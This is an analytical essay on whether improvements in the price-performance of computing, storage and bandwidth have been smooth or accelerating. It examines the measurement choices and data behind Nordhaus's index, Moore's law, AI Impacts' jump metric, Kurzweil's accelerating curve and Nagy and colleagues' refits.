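# How smoothly computing has improved: price-performance trends in processors, storage and communication

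## What price-performance is and what counts as a smooth trend

Computing has been getting cheaper for well over a century. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard unit of calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks did arithmetic by hand, and 2006. Over that period, computing moved from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to microprocessors. A common claim is that progress was smooth, with each new technology continuing roughly where the last one left off and none lifting computing far above its earlier trend. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil holds a stronger version of this claim, and his well-known chart draws one accelerating curve through five kinds of computing device. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in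 *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, quote his view that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially.

People who forecast AI care about how smooth these trends are because they disagree over how abruptly AI will improve. If past technologies rarely leapt ahead of trend, that is some evidence that AI won't either. The research group AI Impacts searched for past leaps for this reason. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses the frequency of such leaps as a baseline, to be adjusted for evidence specific to AI.

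Forecasters also use hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts notes that they often extend the price trend to see when the necessary hardware becomes cheap. An unexpected change in the trend therefore moves the predicted date. Suppose the hardware is a thousand times too expensive. If a dollar buys ten times more computing every four years, the pace AI Impacts found over roughly a quarter of a century, the wait is 12 years. At the slower pace it measured for 2011 to 2017 (tenfold every 10 to 16 years), the wait is 30 to 48 years.

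### Units and growth rates

Price-performance is the amount of computing, storage or transmission that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a machine can do per second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the FLOP/s of a GPU (a graphics processor, the type of chip used for most machine learning) by its price in 2024 dollars. The series covers only operations on 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, so that old and new chips are compared on the same task. It therefore excludes the gain from many newer chips running much faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

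The choice of performance measure affects the measured growth rate quite a lot. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several datasets and found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, while its preferred estimate for FLOP/s per dollar was tenfold growth every 7.7 years.

Because the growth is so fast, ordinary percentages become awkward, and economists tend to use the logarithmic growth rate instead. If price-performance goes from $P_1$ to $P_2$ over $T$ years, the rate is

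$$g = \frac{\ln(P_2/P_1)}{T}$$

A rate of 0.693 means a doubling every year. As Nordhaus explains, the advantage of this measure is that rises and falls are symmetrical. A doubling is +0.693 and a halving is −0.693, whereas in ordinary percentages they are +100% and −50%. At a rate of $g$, the doubling time is $0.693/g$ years. For example, tenfold growth in four years is a rate of 0.58 and a doubling time of 1.2 years. When growth is exponential, the doubling time is constant and the trend is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic axis.

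A trend also depends on which machines are plotted. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) kept only the values that no earlier value had beaten. This series of records is called the frontier. It is useful when historical data are patchy, because it requires data only on the best technology at each date. But a frontier can never fall, and a new technology doesn't appear on it until one of its machines beats the best of the old kind, so the frontier omits any years of slow early development.

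### What Moore's law is about

People often use Moore's law as shorthand for all of this, though it concerns neither speed nor the price of computation. Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his original observation on manufacturing costs. Putting more components on one piece of silicon at first lowers the cost per component, because the cost of the silicon and its package is spread over more of them. Beyond a certain number of components, so many circuits are defective that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit.

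The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which implied 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost of each component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. He had little evidence for the trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964.

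Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Annual doubling from 1959 to 1975 is 16 doublings, or a factor of about 65,000. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, together 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. Moore thought this last source was nearly exhausted and could add at most another factor of four, while the other two could continue as before. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. (Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given a doubling every 1.7 years, so his figure was slightly cautious.) The modern form of the law uses the two-year interval, and Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that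 transistor counts have doubled at about that rate for more than 50 years.

Buyers care about speed and cost, and a chip's transistor count is only loosely related to either. A chip with twice as many transistors may run at the same clock rate, and it may cost more. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. More recently, price-performance has sometimes improved more slowly than Moore's law. In a 2022 comparison, the research group Epoch AI listed a doubling time of 2 years for Moore's law and 2.95 years for the FLOP/s per dollar of top GPUs.

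Nordhaus's figure needs correcting because he gives the doubling time in Moore's revised forecast as 18 months, while Moore's 1975 paper gives two years. The 18-month figure came from David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, who was talking about speed. If Nordhaus used 18 months as his baseline, as seems likely, the gap against Moore's actual forecast is closer to 30 percentage points.

### Jumps, changes of rate and stalls

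Moore's 1975 forecast shows why "smooth" is too vague a word. He predicted that growth would slow from doubling every year to doubling every two years, with no sudden jump or drop. Yet over ten years, that change reduces total growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

A level jump is an abrupt gain far above what the earlier trend predicted. A change of rate is a lasting change in the slope, with no jump in level. A stall is a change of rate that leaves little or no improvement. A trend can have no level jumps and still have many changes of rate, including stalls. For someone predicting what computing will cost in 20 years, the slope may well matter more than level jumps.

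Nordhaus's estimates for the postwar decades show how much the slope can vary. The cost of computing fell at a logarithmic rate of about 0.22 a year from 1975 to 1985 and 0.74 a year from 1985 to 1995. The slower rate makes computing about 9 times cheaper in a decade, and the faster one about 1,700 times. (His regression can't settle whether there were jumps as well, since it fits connected straight segments and so rules them out by construction.)

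Jumps and changes of rate often occur together. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reviewed the 38 technological trends that AI Impacts had studied by then and found 15 with a fairly sharp change of rate. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. The rate can also change without a jump. When a technology that started out worse but has been improving faster overtakes the incumbent, the trend for the best available technology becomes steeper at that point but remains continuous.

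### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years early the new value arrived. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took 5, so the development came 95 years early.

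A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. The calculation subtracts the time that actually passed, so if nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the score is zero. The measure therefore can't detect a stall or the recovery from one.

Some jumps are only artefacts of bad data. If the earlier points are few or noisy, almost any new value will miss the line through them. AI Impacts therefore calls a jump "robust" only when a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. Of 88 jumps of at least ten years, 20 met this subjective standard. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are better read as an upper limit on how common jumps are.

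Counting in years is awkward for computing because its trends are fast. On an exponential trend with growth rate $g$, a technology that arrives $D$ years early beats the expected value by a factor of $e^{gD}$, which grows exponentially with $g$.

| Earlier trend | Factor above trend for a 10-year jump | Factor above trend for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.35 | 20 |
| Tenfold every 16 years | 4.2 | 1.8 million |
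| Doubling every 2 years | 32 | about $10^{15}$ |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 316 | $10^{25}$ |

The first row is roughly the pace Nordhaus found before the 1940s. At that pace, a machine a third better than expected is a moderate jump. When price-performance doubles every two years, a chip that is suddenly 20 times cheaper than expected doesn't qualify as even a moderate jump, though it would transform the industry. At that rate, a large jump would have to exceed the seven-trillion-fold gain since 1850. The definition therefore nearly guarantees that modern computing has no large jumps, so their absence is weak evidence of smoothness. The 10-year threshold is a more meaningful test, but still lenient.

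### How the curve and the spacing of the data change the answer

Every estimate of a jump depends on a guess about where the trend was heading. For example, a quantity that doubles every two years grows from 1 to 64 in 12 years and reaches 128 two years later. Someone who assumes the trend is exponential sees nothing unusual, but someone who assumes it is linear sees an average gain of 5.25 units a year followed by a gain of 64 units, or about 12 years of progress in 2. Under the linear assumption, this steady doubling just passes the threshold for a moderate jump.

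AI Impacts uses rules of thumb to choose the trend. Its researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow another shape, and lean towards exponential when in doubt. They keep the old trend after one surprisingly fast step, but generally start a new one after two in a row. These rules seem reasonable, but they don't cover superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. Such growth repeatedly outpaces any exponential fitted to its past. The clearest case in the AI Impacts collection is outside computing. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships shows eleven jumps under the usual rules, but none of more than ten years' progress when measured against a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a finite date.

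Nagy and colleagues fitted four types of curve to long records of computing speed, storage and bandwidth, and to the cost of each. They could reject a plain exponential in all six cases, but could not choose between the other three: a hyperbolic curve, a double exponential (where the growth rate itself rises exponentially) and a pair of exponentials joined at a break. These three are almost identical over the period of the data, although they diverge widely afterwards. The records are therefore compatible with either a sudden change of rate at a particular date or gradual acceleration without a break.

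The spacing and accuracy of the data matter too. Grace (2017) points out that on a chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the overall line can look convincing even if each point is accurate only to within three. But the same noise can hide several years of progress or stagnation, so such a chart shows little about any short period. Sparse records also make the timing of improvements uncertain. When AI Impacts knows only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, it records it at 2015, which can make an early improvement look as if it came on schedule.

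A trend can be smooth over a decade but uneven from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

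## How adding machines and modern computers are put on one scale

Comparing a Victorian clerk with a 2006 PC requires a task that both can do and that people want from both. No task fits well. A clerk could add columns of figures, but few people buy a PC for that, and a clerk couldn't do newer tasks such as simulating a car crash.

Nordhaus measured each generation of machines on tasks of its own time, then linked the measures into a chained index of speed in which hand calculation equals one. Ideally, he would have tracked the price of the changing bundle of tasks people computed each year, weighting each task by its economic importance, but he found almost no records of which tasks people ran or how much each one mattered. His study covers 253 devices, the ones for which he could find at least basic data on price and performance.

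### The chain of measures

Later machines need broader tests, but until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines only added, so the earliest measure is addition time. In a 1909 test by the calculator maker Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the company's machine.

| Period | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
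| To about 1944 | Addition time | Adding numbers of a fixed length |
| 1944 to 1972 | Knight's formula | Arithmetic, input and output, memory, word length |
| 1944 to 1980s | Instructions per second | Basic machine instructions |
| 1984 to 1990 | Dhrystone | A short test program without floating-point arithmetic |
| 1993 onwards | SPEC | Demanding programs, including chess, data compression and fluid dynamics |

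Machines rated on two measures make it possible to convert scores from one to the other. If a computer scores 10 on an old test and 50 on a new one, dividing new scores by five puts them on the old scale. One common reference point is the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s that by convention runs at one million instructions per second (MIPS). Nordhaus estimates that it computes about 150 million times as fast as a person.

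### Moravec's and Knight's formulas

Addition times alone can't rank machines that handle numbers of different lengths or multiply at very different speeds. The computer scientist Hans Moravec proposed treating computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \text{word length}/2}{(7 \times \text{add time} + \text{multiply time})/8}$$

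Memory and word length (the size of the numbers a machine handles in one step) are measured in bits, and times are measured in seconds. The numerator is a rough count of the information involved in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication.

Nordhaus assumes that a person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Five decimal digits are 16.6 bits, and he allows one decimal digit of memory, or 3.32 bits. The numerator is 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, and the average operation takes (49 + 80)/8 = 16.1 seconds. Dividing gives 0.99, or about one unit of computer power.

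For comparison, Nordhaus (2002) lists the ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1946, at 5,000 additions or 385 multiplications a second, with ten-digit words (33.2 bits) and 660 bits of fast memory. These figures come from *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the study with a machine-by-machine appendix. The numerator is 6 + 9.4 + 16.6 = 32.0 and the average operation takes 0.0005 seconds, so the ENIAC's power is about 64,000. Nearly all of the gain came from faster arithmetic, since the time per operation fell by a factor of about 32,000 while the numerator only doubled.

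Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published a more elaborate rating in 1966. It used about 30 machine characteristics, according to Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023), with separate weights for scientific and commercial work. Knight got the weights from the mix of operations in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs run on IBM machines. Nordhaus condenses the formula to

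$$\text{power} = 10^6 \times \frac{(\text{word length} - 7) \times \text{memory}}{\text{calculation time} + \text{input-output time}}$$

His 2002 version takes the square root of the fraction, and the 2007 version does not. Doubling the memory therefore raises the score by 41% in the 2002 version and by 100% in the 2007 version. In both, memory counts for far more than in Moravec's formula, where doubling it adds only one bit to the numerator.

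This matters for a machine like ENIAC, which could hold only about twenty numbers. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which takes most of its early ratings from Knight and sets the VAX to one, rates ENIAC at 0.000018. Nordhaus's 2002 index also sets the VAX to one but draws on Moravec's formula as well, and it rates ENIAC at 0.0015, about 80 times higher. For the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of 1964, Nordhaus's rating is only 6.5 times higher. Speed therefore grew about 290,000-fold from ENIAC to the CDC 6600 on McCallum's figures, but 24,000-fold on Nordhaus's.

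Two reasonable ways of rating the same machines thus give estimates of progress over less than two decades that differ by a factor of 12. But at the growth rates of the time, that difference amounts to about four years' progress, well short of the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump.

### From speed to cost

To get a cost per calculation, Nordhaus counts 10% of a machine's price as interest and 10% as depreciation each year, and spreads this over 2,000 hours of use. A $10,000 computer therefore costs $2,000 a year, or $1 an hour. He adds operating costs, divides by the machine's speed and adjusts for inflation. In the 2002 appendix, the machine itself makes up less than a fifth of the total for a 1905 Burroughs adding machine, presumably because most of the cost is the operator's wage, but 96% for ENIAC.

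Using the same assumptions for every era is crude. The assumed 2,000 hours of use a year is one full-time job, but a computer can run day and night, which would cut its hourly capital cost by up to three quarters. Depreciation raises the cost, because a computer loses much more than the assumed 10% of its value in a year if an equally fast replacement soon costs half as much. These errors partly offset each other, and a factor of two or three hardly matters in a trillionfold trend. It matters more before the Second World War, when the entire gain from skilled clerk to mechanical calculator was perhaps tenfold.

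### Testing the chain

Small errors at each link in the chain could add up over eleven orders of magnitude. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell PC on the kind of arithmetic the clerk did. A trillion additions of two five-digit numbers took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications of three three-digit numbers took 60 seconds. He reports that Moravec's formula then gives a speed $4.7 \times 10^{11}$ times that of a person, compared with $4.1 \times 10^{11}$ from the chained index.

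The agreement is probably less close than it looks. Putting the published times into the published formula, with a 32-bit word and 256 megabytes of memory, gives about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$, and no plausible memory size would account for the difference. If the lower figure is right, the index is too high by a factor of 2.7. Over six decades, an error of that size would inflate the average growth rate, about 45 percent a year, by less than two percentage points.

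The check also compares only the two ends of the chain, so an index that was ten times too high in 1950 but correct again by 2000 would pass. In further support of the index, Nordhaus found that it grew at very nearly the same rate as addition speed from 1900 to 1978. This agreement is partly built in, because before 1944 the index relies on addition times.

Other comparisons suggest that different performance measures rank machines similarly but differ more on how quickly machines are improving. Shape of Code collected four sets of ratings for computers of the 1950s to the 1980s. Where two sets covered the same machines, the scores fell around a straight line on logarithmic axes. But growth rates match only if that line has a slope of one. AI Impacts cites an estimate that FLOP/s rises as MIPS to the power 0.89, so a thousandfold gain in MIPS corresponds to about a 470-fold gain in FLOP/s.

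Modern benchmarks also disagree about the rate of improvement. Nordhaus compared two tests of everyday PC software on 30 machines released over 11 months. The scores had a correlation of 0.96, but performance per dollar improved by 24% a year on one test and 38% on the other. He never found out why. From 1992 to 2002, his own index grew ten percentage points a year faster than one of these tests showed, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.7.

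### How the method could create or hide a jump

His summary table uses the median machine of each decade, so changes in the mix of machines can look like changes in technology. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median computer only doubled in speed and its memory halved, probably because small, cheap personal computers had entered the sample. The cost of computation fell about twelvefold over the same period. A median can also hide a jump, because one exceptional machine barely moves it, while a series tracking the best machine available would show the jump immediately.

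The same table appears to contain a misprint. It shows the cost of computation tripling between the 1940s and the 1950s, but Nordhaus also reports that cost fell by 39% a year over that interval. The two figures agree only if an exponent in the table has lost its minus sign. With the sign restored, the cost fell about 34-fold.

Data from before 1945 are the weakest part of the series. Nordhaus gathered figures on 32 early technologies and considered 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. Many of these machines couldn't multiply, so he assumed that operators multiplied by repeated addition. The estimates also depend on the operator's skill. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on addition problems that took the US Army's best electric-calculator operator 120 seconds. That result would make the abacus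 about 4.5 times as fast as calculating by hand, but the standard for the lowest Japanese abacus licence implies only 1.1 times.

Errors of this size are serious because pre-war progress was so slow. A factor of three equals 37 years of progress at 3% a year, but less than two and a half years at the postwar average of 45%. The sources also disagree about the overall pre-war gain. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, puts calculators a thousandfold ahead of manual methods by 1940, while Nordhaus puts the best pre-war machines at 10 to 100 times manual speed. A lower pre-war level makes any jump in the 1940s appear larger.

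Another problem is that older machines couldn't do many later tasks at all. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, built for the 1890 US census, could count punched cards but couldn't subtract or multiply, yet the 2002 index rates it nearly ten times as fast as a person. The SPEC tests of 2000 include a problem from quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics, that no clerk could have attempted. Nordhaus argues that if anything this makes his index understate progress, since these newer tasks were unavailable at any price a century ago. He is probably right, but this also means the index may show no jump when a new machine first makes a task possible.

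### Data that several studies share

According to AI Impacts, three studies of MIPS per dollar since the 1940s found tenfold growth every 5, 5 and 5.6 years. The studies aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Nordhaus started from a list of machines compiled by Moravec, found some of it inaccurate, and set out to check it against original sources. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a dataset by Koh and Magee that came largely from Moravec. The third study, by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, used McCallum's table. AI Impacts considers this study more independent because the table doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec. However, the table's early entries rest mostly on Knight, whose ratings Nordhaus also used, and Nordhaus took many of his later figures from McCallum. The source list for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations*,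 also includes Moravec's computer data and his book *Mind Children*.

Agreement between these studies is only weak evidence that their numbers for machines built before the mid-1960s are right, because an error by Moravec or Knight could appear in several of them. Even for the more recent years of 1987 to 1994, Moravec credits his figures to students in a computer architecture class at New York University.

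### Why official price indexes fall more slowly

Government price indexes for computers fall far more slowly than Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing. He lists the US index for computers and peripherals as falling by 18.7% a year after inflation from 1969 to 2004, while his own measure fell by 50.7% a year over almost the same period. If both are treated as logarithmic rates over 35 years, the government index fell about 700-fold and Nordhaus's measure about 50-million-fold.

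The official indexes mostly use hedonic regression. Statisticians estimate how much each feature of a computer, such as clock speed, memory or disk size, adds to its price. If a new model offers more memory for the same money, they count the value of the extra memory as a price cut. Nordhaus objects that these features are inputs rather than performance. One official regression for desktop PCs had a variable for speakers but none for benchmark scores. The estimates can also be unstable. In a careful academic study that Nordhaus cites, the value attached to speed changed more than tenfold from year to year, and the estimated annual price decline from 1989 to 1992 ranged from 9.7% to 36.6%, depending on how the regression was specified.

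Another reason for the gap is that a computer's price covers more than computation. In late 2005 a Dell PC cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. Nordhaus counts a doubling of speed at the same price as a halving of cost, while an index for the whole computer gives speed only part of the weight. Suppose computation is a quarter of a PC's value and its cost falls by 57% a year, while the cost of everything else falls by 15%. The combined index then falls by about 26% a year, close to the official 28.6% for PCs from 1990 to 2004. The 15% is illustrative, but this weighting could explain much of the gap. It would also fit the official index for semiconductors, which fell by 50.5% a year over the same period, not far from Nordhaus's estimate for computation.

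The gap narrows in more recent data. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) linked three versions of the SPEC tests to track the cost of processor performance up to 2022. Their percentages use base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms, cost fell by 0.45 a year from 2000 to 2005, 0.21 from 2005 to 2015 and 0.03 from 2015 to 2022. The official index they chose fell by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03 a year over the same periods. That index covers "other semiconductor devices", which include parts such as wafers and heat sinks, so the early gap may partly reflect a poor match with processors.

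The later convergence depends heavily on one of the four SPEC measures, the cost of speed on a single floating-point task. After 2015, that cost rose at 0.14 a year, while the cost of floating-point throughput (many tasks at once) fell at 0.10. Without the single-task measure, the average cost of computation was still falling almost three times as fast as the official index.

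## The claim of accelerating growth across five computing technologies

Kurzweil's chart plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at each date since about 1900. In *celebrating* (2020), a selection of his essays, he describes Moore's law as only the fifth source of exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. In his account, when each technology could not be improved further, another replaced it. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. The New York Review of Books quotes him as expecting another technology to take over from silicon "without missing a beat".

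The line on the chart also bends upwards, although the axis is logarithmic. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* puts the doubling time of price-performance at three years at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year in the early 2000s. Overlapping S-curves might explain why successive technologies form a continuous line, but the acceleration needs a separate explanation, and Kurzweil offers a mathematical one.

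### The model behind the curve

The model closely resembles an earlier one by Moravec, whose machine data Kurzweil also used. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes $W$ for the world's knowledge and $V$ for computer speed. He first assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that $V = e^W$. For example, a circuit that fits twice as many gates into the same space and a design that gets twice the computation from the same gates together multiply speed by four. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed becomes infinite at a finite date.

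Moravec thought $V = e^W$ too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker links and was surprised by how weak they had to be to keep speed from becoming infinite in a finite time. Speed still becomes infinite with $V = W^2$, and growth slows to an exponential only at about $V = W$.

Kurzweil starts from that last case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. His $V$ is calculations per second per unit of cost, and it is proportional to knowledge. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to $V$:

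$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V = c_1 c_2 W$$

The solution is $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$, an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. Kurzweil then adds the resources that society devotes to computation, $N$, and assumes that they grow exponentially too. Knowledge now grows with computing power times resources:

$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

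Dividing by $W$ and integrating gives

$$W = A \exp\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

where $A$ is a constant. This is a double exponential. The growth rate of $W$, and so of price-performance, is $c_1 c_2 N$, which means that it rises in exact proportion to spending. If spending is constant, the acceleration disappears and the ordinary exponential returns. (Kurzweil also derives a double exponential from network effects, by adding a term $W \ln W$ to the growth of knowledge, but he offers no measurements of that term.)

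The appendix also fits a curve to the twentieth-century machines. With $S$ for calculations per second per $1,000, it is

$$S = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year} - 1900)/100} - 11}$$

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time on the curve | Doubling time Kurzweil states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | 3 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years | about 1 year |
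| 2023 | $10^{16}$ | 0.9 years | |

The last value is Kurzweil's estimate of a human brain's computing capacity, so the curve is also his forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023.

The fitted curve fits the model poorly. The number 3.4 is the factor by which the growth rate rises in a century. Since the model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, it implies that spending on computation rose only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or 1.2% a year. Spending must have risen far more than that. Even at 5% a year, it would have risen about 130-fold, and the model would have price-performance doubling every 11 days by 2000. The model has the right general shape, but extra spending seems to have accelerated growth much less than it assumes.

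The assumption that computers speed up their own improvement is also doubtful for the first half of the century. Kurzweil notes that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. An adding machine of 1910 can't have contributed much to the design of its successor. The early decades look more like Moravec's case of people working unaided, in which steady effort produces ordinary exponential growth.

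### Refitting the long records

Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales tested the acceleration on data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. Koh and Magee tracked three functions: storing information, moving it and computing with it. For each they compiled one series for performance and one for performance per dollar, six in all:

- storage per unit of volume, and per dollar, from punch cards through magnetic tape and disk to optical disks
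- bandwidth, and bandwidth per kilometre per dollar, from single cables through coaxial cable to optical fibre
- instructions per second, and per dollar, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits

All six series are frontiers, and five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate.

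Nagy and colleagues replaced the straight line with a more flexible family of curves:

$$y(t) = \left(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $y$ is the performance measure, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the level and pace, and the shape parameter $\lambda$ determines whether growth speeds up. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential $e^{\alpha + \beta t}$. A positive $\lambda$ gives slower growth than an exponential (a straight line at $\lambda = 1$), and a negative $\lambda$ gives a hyperbola. The test is therefore whether the $\lambda$ estimated from the data differs from zero.

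The parameter has a simple meaning. At any moment the doubling time is

$$\frac{0.693\,\left(1 + \lambda(\alpha + \beta t)\right)}{\beta}$$

which changes by $0.693\lambda$ years each year. If $\lambda$ is −0.029, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about two years per century.

They also changed the treatment of errors. Ordinary regression assumes each point's distance from the trend is independent of its neighbours' distances. That is unrealistic here, because a technology that is ahead of trend one year will probably be ahead the next, and treating such points as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. Nagy and colleagues let the correlation between two errors fade with the time between them, as $e^{-|t-t'|/\rho}$. If $\rho$ were ten years, errors one year apart would have a correlation of 0.90, and errors ten years apart 0.37. They chose this form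 because it fitted better than three alternatives.

Even with this allowance, $\lambda$ was significantly below zero in all six series. A second test compared the exponential with two exponentials joined at a break, with the break date chosen by computer, and again rejected the single exponential in every series. This test probably finds breaks a little too often, because it searches many possible dates for the best one. The six results are also not fully independent, since the two series for each function share much of their hardware. But storage and bandwidth use different devices from computation, so acceleration in all three is still decent evidence that long-run growth was faster than exponential.

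The data are much weaker evidence of which kind of acceleration it was. Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. The two-piece exponential scored best overall, beating the hyperbola on every series except bandwidth. The double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four of the six series. All these differences were too small to settle which curve was right. The researchers distrusted the two-piece curve despite its scores, because a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. Unlike Nordhaus, who saw a real break around the Second World War, they didn't interpret their break dates as technological revolutions.

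Kurzweil's figures show how hard it is to tell hyperbolic growth from double exponential growth. His doubling times of three, two and one years, spaced half a century apart, fall on a straight line, as they would under hyperbolic growth. Under double exponential growth, a doubling time that fell from three years to one would be about 1.7 years at the midpoint, which rounds to two.

The choice between a hyperbola and a double exponential greatly affects forecasts. If the doubling time keeps falling in a straight line, it reaches zero and performance becomes infinite, which would happen around 2050 with Kurzweil's three figures. No physical device can do infinitely many calculations per second, so a hyperbola has to fail before its final date, however well it fits the past. Nagy and colleagues found the estimated dates much too uncertain to be meaningful. They add that other limits could take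 effect sooner, such as the cost of a chip factory, which by one account they cite was doubling every three years. A double exponential never becomes infinite, but Kurzweil's formula still gives $10^{58}$ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2100.

Nagy and colleagues suggest a reason why progress might follow their formula. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last of them is ready. The arrival date then follows one of three standard probability distributions for extreme values. With some further assumptions about how cost depends on the chance that the innovation has already arrived, performance follows exactly the curve above. The sign of $\lambda$ depends on which of the three distributions applies, and the theory doesn't predict which one does, so it is as compatible with a slowdown as with acceleration.

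### Disputes over the data

Critics of the long curve have mostly attacked the selection of points. The venture investor Steve Jurvetson, who has kept extending Kurzweil's chart, shows an analytical engine at about 1898. Charles Babbage designed the analytical engine in the 1830s, but nobody had built a complete one by 1898, so its speed and price can only be guesses. The chart also includes a machine from the 1890 US census. Nordhaus reports that Hollerith's tabulator processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in a government test in 1889. That is about one card every two seconds, but the number of calculations per card depends on what one counts as a calculation.

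*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* makes a broader complaint, suggesting that Kurzweil picked his examples and that plenty of technologies break his law. Koh and Magee's six series partly answer this, since they cover whole functions rather than favoured products, but they can't answer it for technology in general. Even within computing, Muehlhauser and Rieber found by 2014 that two common kinds of memory chip were getting cheaper more slowly than before.

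Much of the evidence for curvature depends on a small number of early points. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, price-performance rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. In an early draft of his study, Nordhaus instead puts the gain over the whole century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold, followed by growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. If he is right, the record looks less like steady acceleration and more like two straight lines with a bend during the war. Jurvetson himself, quoted by Nagy and colleagues, has warned that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Using a computer to place the break reduces this problem, but it doesn't make up for the lack of data on pre-war machines.

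Using only record values also hides stalls. If no machine beats the record for ten years, the frontier has no entries for those years, and a curve fitted through the remaining points treats the stall as missing data. A stall at the end of the series doesn't appear at all. Because the historical data are patchy, a frontier is a reasonable way to measure long-run growth, but it is poor evidence that progress never paused.

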